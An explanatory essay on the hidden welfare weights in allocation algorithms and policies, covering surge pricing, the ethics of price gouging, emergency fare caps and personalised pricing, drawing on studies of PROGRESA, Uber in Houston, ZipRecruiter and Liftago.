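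The values for outcomes are much less certain. Because parents decide how to spend the cash, each β measures how far the policy's valuation of an outcome differs from the parents' own. The policy clearly put extra value on consumption (β₁ = 6.07, interval 4.04 to 7.19). The estimate for a sick day is −0.05 (interval −0.52 to 0.56), so the policy may have valued children's health more than their parents did, less, or equally. The estimate for a missed school day is −0.48, with an interval that only just excludes zero (−1.33 to −0.03), and Björkegren and colleagues also treat it as imprecise.

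The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. The residents' typical answers implied a weight for indigenous households about 7 percent higher than for others, whereas the programme's weight for them was lower. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), a plain-language account by the same researchers, calls the exercise a "value audit". It suggests that a local organisation could run one on a proposed vaccine allocation without the government's permission and take the results to a public hearing.

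### What an audit of a firm would need

An audit of a ride-hailing company would need to estimate how much each rider gains from a ride. The amount a rider pays can't measure that gain, because it already reflects income. The Mexican surveys recorded food, illness and school attendance, while a ride-hailing app mostly records trips and fares. Kasy and Abebe point out that A/B tests can provide the random variation needed to estimate effects. But companies run those tests and usually keep the data to themselves, and someone would still have to measure an outcome that matters to riders, such as whether they got to work on time.

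The analyst would also have to include profit in the objective. If the software sends the car to Ben because he will pay $50, an analyst who leaves out revenue will wrongly conclude that the company gives extra weight to Ben's welfare. The analyst would need to account for differences in cost too. PROGRESA paid nearly the same amount to every household in the study, but a rider twenty minutes away costs more to collect than one around the corner.

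Some firms aren't trying to benefit the people they select. An employer usually wants the applicant who will do the job best, not the one whose life the job would most improve. For these cases, Björkegren and colleagues suggest replacing the applicant's gain with their predicted performance. That would show whose performance the employer values, but an auditor interested in the applicants' welfare would still have to find out what the job was worth to them.

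Published figures allow a rough estimate of how a system weighs different patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If a patient's benefit from the care programme is proportional to their number of conditions, giving these patients equal priority implies that each of a Black patient's conditions counted 79 percent (3.8/4.8) as much as a white patient's. This figure depends heavily on the assumption about benefit, which someone who knew the programme well could reasonably dispute.

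### How far to trust the weights

The same is true of the assumption about money in the Ana and Ben example. Suppose an analyst knows their incomes and the bids of $30 and $50, but not how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises.

| Value of an extra dollar | Ana's benefit compared with Ben's | Weight on Ben's benefit compared with Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 0.6 times | 1 time |
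| Proportional to 1/income (logarithmic) | 3 times | 5 times |
| Proportional to 1/income² | 15 times | 25 times |

Every row describes the same auction with the same winner. In the first row, Ben has the greater need and the auction is perfectly even-handed.

Hammitt argues that the analyst couldn't find out which row is right by watching how people behave, unless she made further strong assumptions. Choices show which of two things a person prefers, but not by how much, and many different utility functions predict the same choices. Some researchers ask people to rate their happiness, which assumes that a step from 6 to 7 means the same to everyone. Others look at how people handle financial risk. Hammitt calls this logically flawed, because a dislike of gambling needn't mean that extra money adds less and less to a person's wellbeing. He notes that Matthew Adler and John Broome defend the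 inference, but only by assuming that people are neutral about risks to wellbeing itself. He concludes that weights are partly a matter of judgement. An honest auditor would therefore report a range, or at least say which assumption they used.

The Mexican results show how much this can matter. The implied weight for indigenous households became positive when Björkegren and colleagues counted consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and also when they used only eligibility rather than the full ranking. An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), estimated the effects with a different technique and put the weight 11.7 percent below other households', compared with about 16 percent below in the published paper. The evidence that the programme undervalued indigenous households is therefore weak. There is better evidence that the ranking exaggerated any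 favouritism towards them, since their weight was much smaller than their rank suggested under each of these approaches. The findings for poor, large and less educated households changed less.

Different sets of weights can also fit the same decisions. An analyst could explain any ranking perfectly by saying that the policy gave more weight to whoever it ranked highly and none to effects. To rule this out, Björkegren and colleagues had to assume that some details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, changed how much a household benefited but not how much weight the policy gave it. This assumption is plausible, but the ranking can't confirm it. Omitting a characteristic can also distort the results. If officials favour one race and the analyst leaves out race, the bias may look like a preference for some level of income.

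The method also assumes that the decisions were good by the decision-maker's own standards, but often they aren't. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) reports product rankings that beat an online platform's own on consumer welfare, number of sales and revenue at once, so no set of positive weights on those three aims could make the platform's ranking the best choice. Standard software for inferring weights from decisions still returns an answer in such cases, which Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, describes as "compromise weights". He proposes searching instead for weights that lead to decisions better than the observed ones in every respect. Those weights may help a company that wants to improve, but they don't describe what the company has been doing.

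### Intended and implied values

Even a precise and unique set of weights wouldn't show what anyone intended. For its first score, PROGRESA classed households as poor or not poor by income, then approximated that classification from characteristics such as housing and occupation. Nobody needed to decide how much an indigenous family's welfare was worth. Officials also couldn't have based the score on the programme's estimated effects, because those came from its own roll-out. In 2003 the government changed the score to give older and smaller households higher priority, and the implied weight for indigenous households rose from −0.174 to 0.062. The increase may have been deliberate, but it could easily have been a side effect.

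Self-interest can lead a firm to act as if it held a value. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) models a platform that gives some weight to consumer surplus as well as its current income, and offers customer retention as a reason. A ride-hailing company that keeps fares low because angry riders would leave may make the same decisions as one that cares about riders.

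To the people affected, this distinction may not matter much. Ana misses her ride whether the company prefers rich customers or has never thought about them. Kasy and Abebe want algorithms judged by their effects on people's lives, and they treat implied weights as a measure of power, which requires no claim about motives. By that measure, Ben has more influence than Ana over where the cars go. Good intentions don't guarantee good effects, either. Hu and Chen prove that, for a common type of classifier, tightening a fairness limit can reduce favourable decisions for both of the groups it compares. Similarly, in the tests of Meta's fairness system, both groups sometimes saw the hair-product ad less.

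Motives matter more when assigning blame or predicting what a company will do next. A platform that treats riders well only to stop them leaving will probably treat them worse once its last competitor closes.

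## Surge pricing and rationing by willingness to pay

When cars run short, ride-hailing companies raise the fare for everyone in the area until enough people give up. They don't hold auctions between riders like Ana and Ben.

Suppose a concert ends and 100 people nearby want a ride at the usual $18, but only 60 drivers are close. The software multiplies the fare by 1.5. At $27, 25 riders take a bus, walk or phone a relative instead. Fifteen drivers a few streets away see the higher fare on their maps and come over, so there are now 75 drivers for 75 riders. Once the crowd has gone, the multiplier falls back to 1.

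The October 2020 draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, by the economist Juan Camilo Castillo, describes Uber's surge pricing in Houston in 2017. Uber set a separate price multiplier for each patch of the city about 400 metres across and updated it every two minutes, based on how many drivers were free nearby and how many people had recently opened the app. About 78 percent of riders saw a multiplier of 1. The rest usually saw less than 2 and rarely more than 3.

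Uber usually justifies surge pricing by the drivers it attracts. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, tested this with an outage that hid the surge map from some drivers in ten cities, and found that seeing the map explained between 10 and 60 percent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. Castillo estimates a fairly modest effect in Houston. If a driver is equally likely to go in any of four directions, and a surge of about 1.5 raises expected earnings in one of them by $3, the chance of going that way rises from 25 to 30 percent.

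There is less evidence that a sudden surge leads drivers to start work. Castillo's model leaves this effect out because a current surge is a poor guide to fares more than ten minutes ahead, and because 94 percent of drivers started their shifts outside the central area he studied. He also found no significant evidence that drivers worked longer when fares rose. Drivers do plan around predictable busy times, so surge pricing can put more cars on the road on an ordinary Saturday night, but an unexpected surge probably just moves cars from one part of the city to another.

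### How low fares can reduce the number of rides

Keeping the fare at $18 after the concert seems kinder, even if some people miss out. But a low fare at a busy time can also reduce the total number of rides. A working car is either idle, on its way to a pickup or carrying a rider, and the number of rides per hour is

60 × (cars − idle cars) / (minutes per pickup + minutes per trip)

Suppose a city has 100 cars and the average trip takes 15 minutes. If the fare is high enough to leave 25 cars idle, one of them is usually close to the next rider, and a pickup takes perhaps 3 minutes. The other 75 cars complete 250 rides an hour. If the fare is so low that riders take every car, the next free car may be on the far side of town. With 15-minute pickups, all 100 cars complete only 200 rides an hour.

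*Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) explains how distant pickups make a shortage of cars worse. Drivers spend more of each hour travelling to riders, so they earn less and some go home. The remaining cars are then even further from riders. An earlier version with the same title (Castillo and Weyl, 2016) opens by asking why dynamic pricing is more common in ride-hailing than in cinemas. A cinema with cheap tickets turns people away but still fills every seat.

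Castillo and colleagues examined Uber's records for Manhattan and found that surge pricing seemed to prevent wild goose chases for most of the day. The conditions for them still arose fairly regularly in quiet hours and in areas with few cars, and cancellations and waiting times jumped when they did. One of the colleagues, Knoepfle, worked at Uber, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion. But the economist Richard Arnott had described the same problem in taxi dispatch in 1996, before Uber existed.

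A company could avoid wild goose chases without raising fares by turning down some requests, or by matching riders only with nearby cars and letting everyone else wait. Castillo and colleagues object that turning down requests makes the service unreliable, and that riders in a queue wouldn't know how long they had to wait. Their interviews suggested that Uber's managers would hate to give up showing riders a car on its way immediately after a request. That objection is commercial rather than moral, and a queue would at least ignore income. Uber later began matching riders and drivers in batches, which may also have made wild goose chases rarer, since the theory assumes that the app sends a car the moment a request arrives.

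### Who gained and lost in Houston

Avoiding long pickups helps both riders and drivers, but surge pricing doesn't necessarily leave both better off. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo 2025, *Econometrica*) estimates its effect on each group.

The October 2020 draft describes the data, about half a million trips from central Houston between March 16 and April 8, 2017. Lyft had left the city, so riders had no rival app to switch to. Uber's records included people who opened the app, saw the fare and left, which is how Castillo could tell what put them off. In his model, someone who has opened the app values a ride at

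U = α + βp + γw + ε

where p is the fare, w is the wait for pickup, α is the usual value of a ride from that place at that hour, and ε covers everything else about the person's situation. β and γ are negative, since people dislike paying and waiting. The person requests a ride if U is above zero. The ratio γ/β is the amount she would pay to save a minute.

Fares and demand rise together, so comparing busy times with quiet ones wouldn't show how riders respond to price. Castillo solved this problem by using the rounding in Uber's surge multipliers. If a system rounds to one decimal place, it shows 1.24 as 1.2 and 1.26 as 1.3, though conditions on the street are almost identical. A difference in ride requests between the two is then probably due to the fare. He found that riders who had already opened the app cared rather little about the fare and a lot about time.

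Castillo then simulated the same market with uniform pricing, in which one multiplier applies everywhere at all times. Compared with uniform pricing, surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15 percent of gross revenue. On the same measure, riders gain 3.57 percent, drivers lose 0.98 percent and Uber's current profit falls by 0.50 percent. The October draft's figures imply revenue of about $12 a trip, so riders gain about 43 cents a trip, drivers lose about 12 cents and Uber loses about 6 cents.

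Riders gain partly because they wait less. Surge pricing also gives scarce cars to the riders who will pay most, whereas under a uniform price the cars go to whoever is nearby. Drivers save about five times as much time per trip as riders do, according to the draft, but riders value each minute so much more that their saving is worth more in dollars. Drivers also care little which rider gets the car.

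Drivers lose because surge pricing lets Uber charge less on average. A single price would have to be high enough to prevent wild goose chases, in which drivers travel far to pick up riders, at busy times, and riders would pay it at quiet times too. The draft's estimate of this price is 1.253 times the base fare. This is much less drastic than Castillo and colleagues' 2017 prediction that banning surge pricing would keep fares close to peak levels all day.

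The result depends on which price Uber would set if it had to charge a uniform one. In the draft, Castillo assumed that Uber would choose the one best for riders, because its actual fares were at the level that maximised rider surplus. If a regulator kept the average fare unchanged, uniform pricing would leave drivers slightly worse off than surge pricing does, not better off.

Castillo's estimates in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* also changed as he revised the paper. The January 2020 draft assumed that Uber maximised a weighted mix of its own profit and the surplus of riders and drivers, and inferred the weights from Uber's prices.

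| Effect of surge pricing, as a share of gross revenue | January 2020 | October 2020 | Published 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | +3.53% | +1.59% | +2.15% |
| Riders | +6.97% | +5.25% | +3.57% |
| Drivers | −1.97% | −1.81% | −0.98% |
| Uber's current profit | −1.42% | −1.77% | −0.50% |

The winners and losers are the same in all three versions, but some of the amounts differ by a factor of two or more, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

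Drivers who work long hours, especially women, lose most from surge pricing. This is probably because they can't work only at busy times, and surge pricing lowers fares at quiet times. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* reports a similar pattern in two Chinese cities, where part-time drivers gained most and full-time drivers least. In Houston, drivers paid a percentage commission on each fare, so a surge raised their pay in proportion, but Uber has since loosened the link between fares and pay.

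### Why people object

Most people don't know what a uniform fare would be, so they compare a surge fare with what they usually pay. The same kind of comparison led 82 percent of respondents to judge a $5 increase on a snow shovel unfair. Kahneman and colleagues got this result from telephone interviews with randomly chosen adults in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. Interviewers read out a short story about a firm and asked whether its action was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. To compare two versions of a story, the researchers put them to different people.

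The other answers suggest that people mind the reason for an increase more than the increase itself. When a grocer paid 30 cents more for each lettuce and charged customers 30 cents more, 79 percent found it acceptable. When a grocer had the only Red Delicious apples in town and raised their price by 25 percent, 63 percent called it unfair, even though the shops had plenty of other apples. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people think customers are entitled to the usual price and the firm to its usual profit, so a firm may pass on a loss but not use a shortage to make more money.

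In *Market Clearing Without Consternation?*, the economist John Horton used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to survey people about Uber's surge pricing. Respondents read how surge pricing works and rated it on a five-point scale from "Very Wrong" to "Very Right". Many disliked it. Each respondent then read one of 18 statements, which they had to treat as true, and rated, on another five-point scale, whether it made the policy seem more or less wrong.

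Opinions improved substantially when respondents read that Uber lowers prices when demand is low. They also improved when an algorithm set the price to keep a car always available within 20 minutes, but got much worse when Uber set it by guessing future demand. Horton suspects that the algorithm makes the high price look like a by-product and shifts some of the blame away from Uber's staff. People judged the policy more harshly if Uber was making high profits than if it was losing money, which is consistent with the Canadian surveys. Opinions barely improved when respondents read that hotels do the same thing.

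Mechanical Turk workers aren't a random sample of the public, and a claim is more persuasive when people are told to accept it as true than when they read it in a company's advertisement. Still, the claim about slack demand is close to Castillo's finding that surge pricing lowers the average fare, so some of the anger may come from not knowing what rides would cost without surge pricing.

Economists are much keener on surge pricing. City A.M.'s *78 per cent of economists agree that Uber's price hikes are good* reports that 78 percent of a panel of academic economists agreed that surge pricing raises consumer welfare. The economists were judging whether consumers gain overall, while the Canadians in the shovel survey were judging whether a shop had behaved fairly, so someone could agree with the economists and still think the shop was wrong.

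### The argument over price gouging

Philosophers discuss the hardest version of this disagreement as price gouging, which means charging far more than usual for things people need after a disaster. Matt Zwolinski defends it in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008). Suppose a man in Ohio hears that a hurricane has cut off the power in Mississippi. He buys twenty generators for $400 each, drives south and sells them for $900 each. His customers would rather pay $900 than go without, so they would have been worse off if he had stayed at home, yet nobody would have blamed him for staying. Zwolinski argues that it is hard to see how a sale that both sides agree to and benefit from could be worse than no sale at all. Philosophers call this the nonworseness claim. He also makes the usual economic points that high prices discourage people from buying more than they need and encourage other sellers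 to come.

In *What's the Matter with Price Gouging?* (2009), Jeremy Snyder is mainly concerned with the family that doesn't have $900. He argues that respect for other people includes caring whether they have fair access to the goods they need to live decently, and that a seller who prices the poor out of these goods fails to show that respect. His argument covers essentials such as water and shelter, not luxuries. It also allows sellers to recover higher costs, the same exception the Canadian respondents made for lettuce.

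Zwolinski replied the same year that we have to judge justice against the real alternatives. If the law caps the price at $450, there are still only twenty generators, and they go to the first twenty people in the queue, who may be neither the poorest nor the neediest. If the man stays in Ohio, there are no generators. Snyder answered that he cares about efficiency too, but as a means of getting everyone enough of the essentials, so efficiency can't settle the matter when the poor still go without.

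Zwolinski's defence depends largely on whether the high price creates the supply. A driver who sets out only because fares have doubled resembles the man with the generators. But if the driver was already parked outside the station, somebody would have got that car at the ordinary fare, and the surge moves it from a person who can't pay double to one who can. The person who loses the car is worse off than she would have been without the surge, so the nonworseness claim doesn't cover her. If sudden surges mostly move cars around the city, the defence is weaker in an unexpected emergency than on New Year's Eve, although moving cars towards people in danger may still matter a great deal.

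In *On Surge Pricing* (2014), Tom Slee also accepts surges on New Year's Eve but opposes them in severe weather, for a different reason. In an emergency, people dig out each other's cars for free, and he thinks that paying some of them a premium makes the volunteers feel foolish and stop. He gives no evidence that surge fares have this effect. It also seems less likely to matter to someone stranded across town, who needs a ride more than help moving a car.

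### Unequal incomes

Snyder's concern about the poor also applies outside emergencies. In *Surge!*, a December 2014 post on the blog Interfluidity, Steve Waldman writes that bids are a poor guide to need when incomes are very unequal, which is the problem Weitzman's formula captures. He also points out that fares that double or quadruple suggest that higher pay attracts few extra drivers, since a small rise would otherwise be enough. If so, a surge mostly decides who gets the existing cars, and the argument for it depends on how well bids measure need.

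Castillo's finding that riders at all income levels gain is the best available answer to Waldman. It refutes the simplest version of the complaint, that surge pricing benefits rich riders at the expense of poor ones. If every income group gains, riders as a whole gain no matter how much a poor rider's dollar counts compared with a rich rider's.

But poorer riders gain mainly from lower fares at ordinary times. In the October draft, the lowest-income riders benefit most and the highest-income riders are roughly indifferent, because poorer riders care more about price and surge pricing lowers the average fare. If the average fare stayed the same, every income group would still gain, but the richest would gain most, because they value their time more highly and lose more when they can't get a car. The finding that poorer riders benefit most therefore depends on Castillo's assumption that Uber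 would raise its fares if it had to charge a uniform price.

An average over several weeks also hides the hours when riders are worse off. In the January draft, the only riders who lose are those who want a car during a couple of hours on Friday afternoon and around midday on Saturday, when prices are highest. A cleaner who saves 40 cents on most of her rides may be better off over the year and still miss the shift she most needed to get to. Castillo's result doesn't measure whether a diner who got the car instead needed it more.

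Uber's records didn't include riders' incomes, so Castillo used the median income of the neighbourhood where each rider seemed to live. A student in a rich district therefore counts as rich. Castillo couldn't identify a home for the riders who took about 13 percent of trips, and people who have given up on ride-hailing don't appear in the records. He compared surge pricing only with a uniform fare, under which luck determines who gets a scarce car. He didn't test a system that tries to find out who needs a car, or one that charges poorer riders less.

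Giving more weight to drivers' welfare could change the verdict on surge pricing. Riders gain 3.57 percent of revenue and drivers lose 0.98 percent, so, leaving aside Uber's profit, surge pricing does more harm than good if a driver's dollar counts for more than about 3.6 times a rider's. Under the logarithmic assumption from the Ana and Ben example, riders would have to earn about 3.6 times as much as drivers. This may be plausible for some trips, since Castillo found that drivers earned only slightly more than the minimum wage after costs, but it would be a very large gap for riders and drivers as a whole.

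Concern for poor drivers can also be a reason to allow high fares. Knowledge Problem's *New York Attorney General Grapples to Regulate New Web-based Businesses*, a blog post opposing limits on surge fares, discusses Jessica Seinfeld's complaint about a $415 fare for sending children to a bar mitzvah and a sleepover during a snowstorm. A cap would have limited what a rich customer could pay a much poorer driver. That is a fair point about this ride, but a high fare doesn't help a poor rider who needs the same car.

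### Sydney and the emergency caps

Uber once used the same formula to set fares during rush hours and disasters. Its prices doubled in New York during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 (Apostolidis, 2014, *How does Uber's surge pricing work*), and critics accused it of gouging. New York already had a law against gouging, passed in the late 1970s when heating oil became expensive. In July 2014 Uber signed a three-year agreement with the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to follow that law (Fox Business, *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*).

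The agreement applied during "abnormal disruptions of the market". According to the Washington Examiner's *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber*, the cap kept fares within the range of the previous 60 days, after excluding the three highest prices. This resembles the benchmark people used in the shovel survey, since both treat recent prices as the fair starting point, but it is more generous to the seller because those 60 days could include some steep Saturday-night surges. Uber also agreed to announce a national policy.

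No such cap was in force in Sydney on December 15, 2014, when a gunman took hostages in a city-centre café. Police were asking people to leave the area, and requests for cars soon exceeded supply, according to SBS's *Uber says sorry over siege price hike*. Uber's software reportedly raised fares fourfold, to a minimum of $100. Uber first defended the increase on Twitter as a way to attract drivers, but within an hour it offered free rides and refunds.

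Eight days later Uber published Curran (2014), *An Apology*, in which it called the failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision". Uber still explained why higher fares bring drivers to an area and blamed poor communication for part of the anger, but it also promised to work on a global policy for disasters. It kept the economic argument but stopped assuming that it justified charging people whatever they would pay to get away from a gunman.

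The free rides also show that a company can pay drivers more without charging riders more, by covering the bonus itself for a day. But free rides don't provide enough cars for everyone, and they attract people who could have walked, so the company still needs a way to decide who goes first.

A cap is cheaper for the company. Before a blizzard in January 2015, Uber limited its fares to 2.8 times the normal level in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, while Lyft set its limit at double (Geier, 2015, *Uber caps price hike during blizzard*). Fares in Houston rarely went above three times the normal level in ordinary weeks, so Uber's limits ruled out only the extremes. Its New York limit still allowed a rise of 180 percent, far more than the 33 percent rise in the price of a shovel that most Canadians objected to.

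Uber also promised to give its proceeds from the blizzard to the American Red Cross. This was probably shrewd as well as generous. When Kahneman and colleagues told respondents that the money from auctioning the last doll before Christmas would go to UNICEF, the share who called the auction unfair fell from 74 to 21 percent. The doll still goes to the highest bidder, so the donation removes the objection to the shop's profit without helping a family that can't afford to bid.

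Emergency caps depend on somebody recognising an emergency, because the software responds only to the number of requests and not to the reason for them. After a bomb exploded in the Chelsea district of New York in September 2016, riders again complained about surge fares, and Fortune (2016) reported that Uber appeared to be refunding them. Unless a person steps in quickly, the first people to leave may see the full surge fare, and a refund does not help those who decide to walk because of the price.

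## Personalised pricing and rival ideas of a fair price

Under surge pricing, two people who request the same ride from the same corner see the same fare. Under personalised pricing, they may not.

The company first collects data about its customers, such as what they have bought, where they live and how they move around its website. It then estimates how sensitive each customer, or each group of similar customers, is to price. The most reliable way to do this is to show randomly chosen people different prices and record who still buys. Finally, it sets a price for each person or group. A seller that wants the most profit would follow a textbook rule:

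(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

A group's price elasticity is the percentage of sales to that group that a seller loses by raising the price 1 percent. If an item costs $10 to supply, the most profitable price is $12.50 for customers with an elasticity of 5 and $20 for customers with an elasticity of 2. The seller could also list the item at $20 for everyone and email the first group a $7.50 coupon. Both methods bring in the same money, but the coupon causes less resentment.

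### What vendors offer and what companies do

In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered eight firms that supply pricing tools to explain how the tools work. The staff's first findings, in FTC (2025), draw on documents from six of the firms, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Some of the tools recommend prices, at intervals ranging from a minute to a month. Others sort shoppers into groups and send each group different promotions, or reorder search results so that a shopper sees the expensive version of a product first. The data can include a shopper's location and past purchases, whether she highlighted a product's name with her mouse, and how much of a video she watched.

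The six firms had at least 250 clients between them, including grocery stores, clothes shops and online casinos. Some of these clients may not charge individuals different prices, because some of the tools use total sales of a product such as eggs to set one price for a group of stores, and some vendors denied that their products set individual prices at all. Several vendors said that their tools raise revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several said that theirs raise margins by 1 to 4 percent or percentage points, but these are sellers' claims about their own products.

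The study's most memorable cases are hypothetical. In one, a shopper chooses fast delivery for infant formula, and the retailer infers that she is a rushed parent who won't be put off by a high price. In another, a pharmacy sends discount codes to people who seldom visit but not to regular customers, because they would buy anyway. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected to publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". His objection has some merit, because the documents show what the tools can do and that businesses buy them, but not what any particular shopper paid.

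Ferguson now chairs the FTC. In October 2026, it ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to describe the data and procedures they use to set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that each company has 45 days to respond and that the orders don't accuse any of them of breaking the law. The answers could fill the gap Ferguson complained about.

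Well-documented cases of personalised pricing are fairly scarce. In an early case from 2000, Amazon used customer data to charge different people different prices for the same bundles of DVDs, and the public reacted angrily (Steinberg, 2019, *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*).

### One price or two

Suppose a company sells a downloadable course that costs nothing to supply. Group A has 100 people, and 100 − p of them will buy at a price of p dollars. Group B has 60 people, and 60 − p of them will buy.

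If the company can tell the groups apart, it earns p(100 − p) from A, which is highest at $50, and p(60 − p) from B, which is highest at $30. If it must charge everyone the same, it earns p(160 − 2p), which is highest at $40.

| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Price for A and B | $50 and $30 | $40 and $40 |
| Share who buy in A and B | 50% and 50% | 60% and 33% |
| Consumer surplus in A and B | $1,250 and $450 | $1,800 and $200 |
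| Total consumer surplus | $1,700 | $2,000 |
| Company's revenue | $3,400 | $3,200 |
| Consumer surplus plus revenue | $5,100 | $5,200 |

The company can't give both groups equal prices and equal access to the course, because group B has worse access when prices are equal. A demand that the company treat both groups the same could therefore mean either equal prices or equal access.

The single price is better for buyers overall and slightly better for buyers and the seller combined. The seller sells 80 courses either way, but with separate prices, some people in B who value the course at $35 buy it while people in A who value it at $45 do not. If B is much poorer, though, the $250 that its members gain from separate prices could matter more than the $550 that A's members lose.

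If group B instead has only 30 people, of whom 30 − p will buy, the company's separate prices are $50 for group A and $15 for group B, and half of each group buys. If it has to charge one price, it makes more money by charging $50 and selling only to A than by cutting the price enough to sell to both. Group A pays $50 either way, so here separate prices help B and the company without hurting anyone. The economic case for personalised pricing is strongest in markets like this one, where a single price would exclude some people entirely.

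A limit on the gap between the two prices can do better still. If the prices may differ by at most $15, the company charges $40 and $25. Only five people in B buy, but A's members save so much that total consumer surplus rises from $1,362.50 to $1,812.50. A regulator could easily set the limit too tight, though. If the law narrows the permitted gap to $10, the company stops trying to sell to B and returns to $50, and consumer surplus falls to $1,250.

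### Four kinds of equality

Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, turn examples of this kind into general results. They consider one seller, two groups and four things that a fair seller might equalise:

- the price
- the share of each group that buys
- the average consumer surplus per member of each group
- the average value that people who don't buy place on the product

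The last of these measures how much non-buyers wanted the product, so a large gap between two groups means that one group's non-buyers are missing out on more than the other's.

Cohen and colleagues prove that no seller can equalise all four unless the two groups value the product equally on average. The proof is short. A group's average valuation always equals

(share who don't buy × their average valuation) + average surplus + (price × share who buy)

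For group A at the single price of $40, this total is 0.4 × 20 + 18 + 0.6 × 40 = 50. For the original group B, it is 2/3 × 20 + 3.33 + 1/3 × 40 = 30. The totals would be equal if all four quantities matched, so at least one of them must differ between the groups.

Usually, not even two of these ideas of fairness can be satisfied at once. When demand falls in a straight line, as in the course example, equal prices can coexist with equal average valuations among non-buyers ($20 in both groups), but no other pair can hold at positive prices and sales. With an exponential demand curve, which is also common, no pair can hold. The separate prices of $50 and $30 gave equal access only because the course cost nothing to supply. If each copy cost the company $20, it would charge $60 and $40, and 40 percent of A would buy but only 33 percent of B.

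The four goals also differ in how they affect the sum of profit and consumer surplus. With straight-line demand, Cohen and colleagues find that pushing the seller towards equal access or equal surplus always lowers this total. Pushing it towards equal valuations among non-buyers always raises the total, and pushing it towards equal prices does so until the seller abandons the poorer market. Their model has a single seller that already knows what each group will pay, so these results may not apply to markets in which rivals compete or companies guess badly. But the impossibility proof is only arithmetic, so it holds under competition too, and a company that promises "fair prices" still has to choose which of the four it means.

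### Recruitment adverts and Prague taxis

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) used two experiments with ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses pay a monthly fee to advertise jobs, to study how personalised prices affect buyers. The company had been charging $99. In the first experiment, it quoted randomly chosen prices to new customers, and the researchers trained a model to predict from each customer's characteristics how it would respond. They used the model to work out the most profitable single price, which was $327, and the most profitable personalised prices. They then tested the predictions in a second experiment on new customers.

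The model predicted that personalised prices would earn 19 percent more profit than the $327 price and 86 percent more than the $99 price, and the second experiment supported that prediction. Total consumer surplus was lower than at $327, yet more than 60 percent of customers were better off, because the losses fell on those willing to pay most. In the second experiment, nearly 70 percent of the customers offered personalised prices were quoted less than $327. The discounts went disproportionately to smaller firms and to firms that offered their employees fewer benefits, so someone who gives extra weight to disadvantaged customers might prefer personalised prices despite the lower total surplus.

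CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, appears to have this experiment in mind when it writes that more than 60 percent of individual consumers pay less under personalisation, mainly those on tighter budgets. But ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and they paid less only compared with $327, a price that Dubé and Misra calculated from the first experiment and that ZipRecruiter had not been charging. Soon afterwards, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 for everyone, including small firms that had been paying $99.

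The other study concerns Liftago, a ride-hailing platform in Prague where taxi drivers bid for each trip. A rider sees several offers, perhaps a cheap car in nine minutes and a more expensive one in four, and picks one or declines them all. Liftago keeps 10 percent of the fare. In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) used 1.9 million ride requests and 5.2 million bids to estimate how much each regular rider cared about money and about waiting. An hour was worth about 3.5 times as much to the quarter of riders who valued their time most as to the quarter who valued it least.

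The researchers then simulated two changes. In the first, Liftago stops the auction and sets each trip's price and the driver's pay itself, without considering who the rider is. In the second, it also uses what it knows about the rider to adjust the price.

| Simulated change | Platform's profit | Drivers' profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the auction to uniform pricing | Nearly triples | −74% | −36% |
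| From uniform to personalised pricing | About +8% | +11 to 13% | −2.5% |

Personalised pricing left 62.5 percent of riders better off than uniform pricing did. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting but fell by about half for those least sensitive to both. The researchers conclude that a platform's power to set prices on both sides of the market is a greater danger than its use of personal data.

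Nobody in Prague paid these simulated prices. The simulation also assumes that drivers would stay after losing three quarters of their profit, which is plausible only because Liftago provided a small part of their income. The 2.5 percent figure depends on the starting point. Riders who went straight from the auction to personalised prices would lose nearly 40 percent of their surplus, and they might not care which part of the change caused the loss.

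Both studies compare personalised prices with a single price that the company wasn't charging. That is the right comparison if the company already uses all its power over prices, and in that case most customers probably gain from personalisation. But being able to estimate what people will pay may prompt a company to start using that power. ZipRecruiter learned from its price experiment that it could more than double its fee.

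### The case for different prices

Defenders of personalised pricing argue that it serves customers whom a single price excludes. Steinberg, who ends up opposing the practice, gives the example of a shop that sells milk at $5. Bill would pay up to $20 and Alex only $4, so Alex goes without. If the shop charges each the most they would pay, both get milk and the shop takes $24. A monopolist that could do this perfectly would serve everyone willing to cover the cost of supply, as a competitive market would. BCG Henderson Institute's *Solving the Paradox of Fair Prices* (2022) makes the same argument from the history of airlines, whose varied fares brought in passengers who could not have afforded a single price. The institute belongs to a consulting firm, but the airline example is strong.

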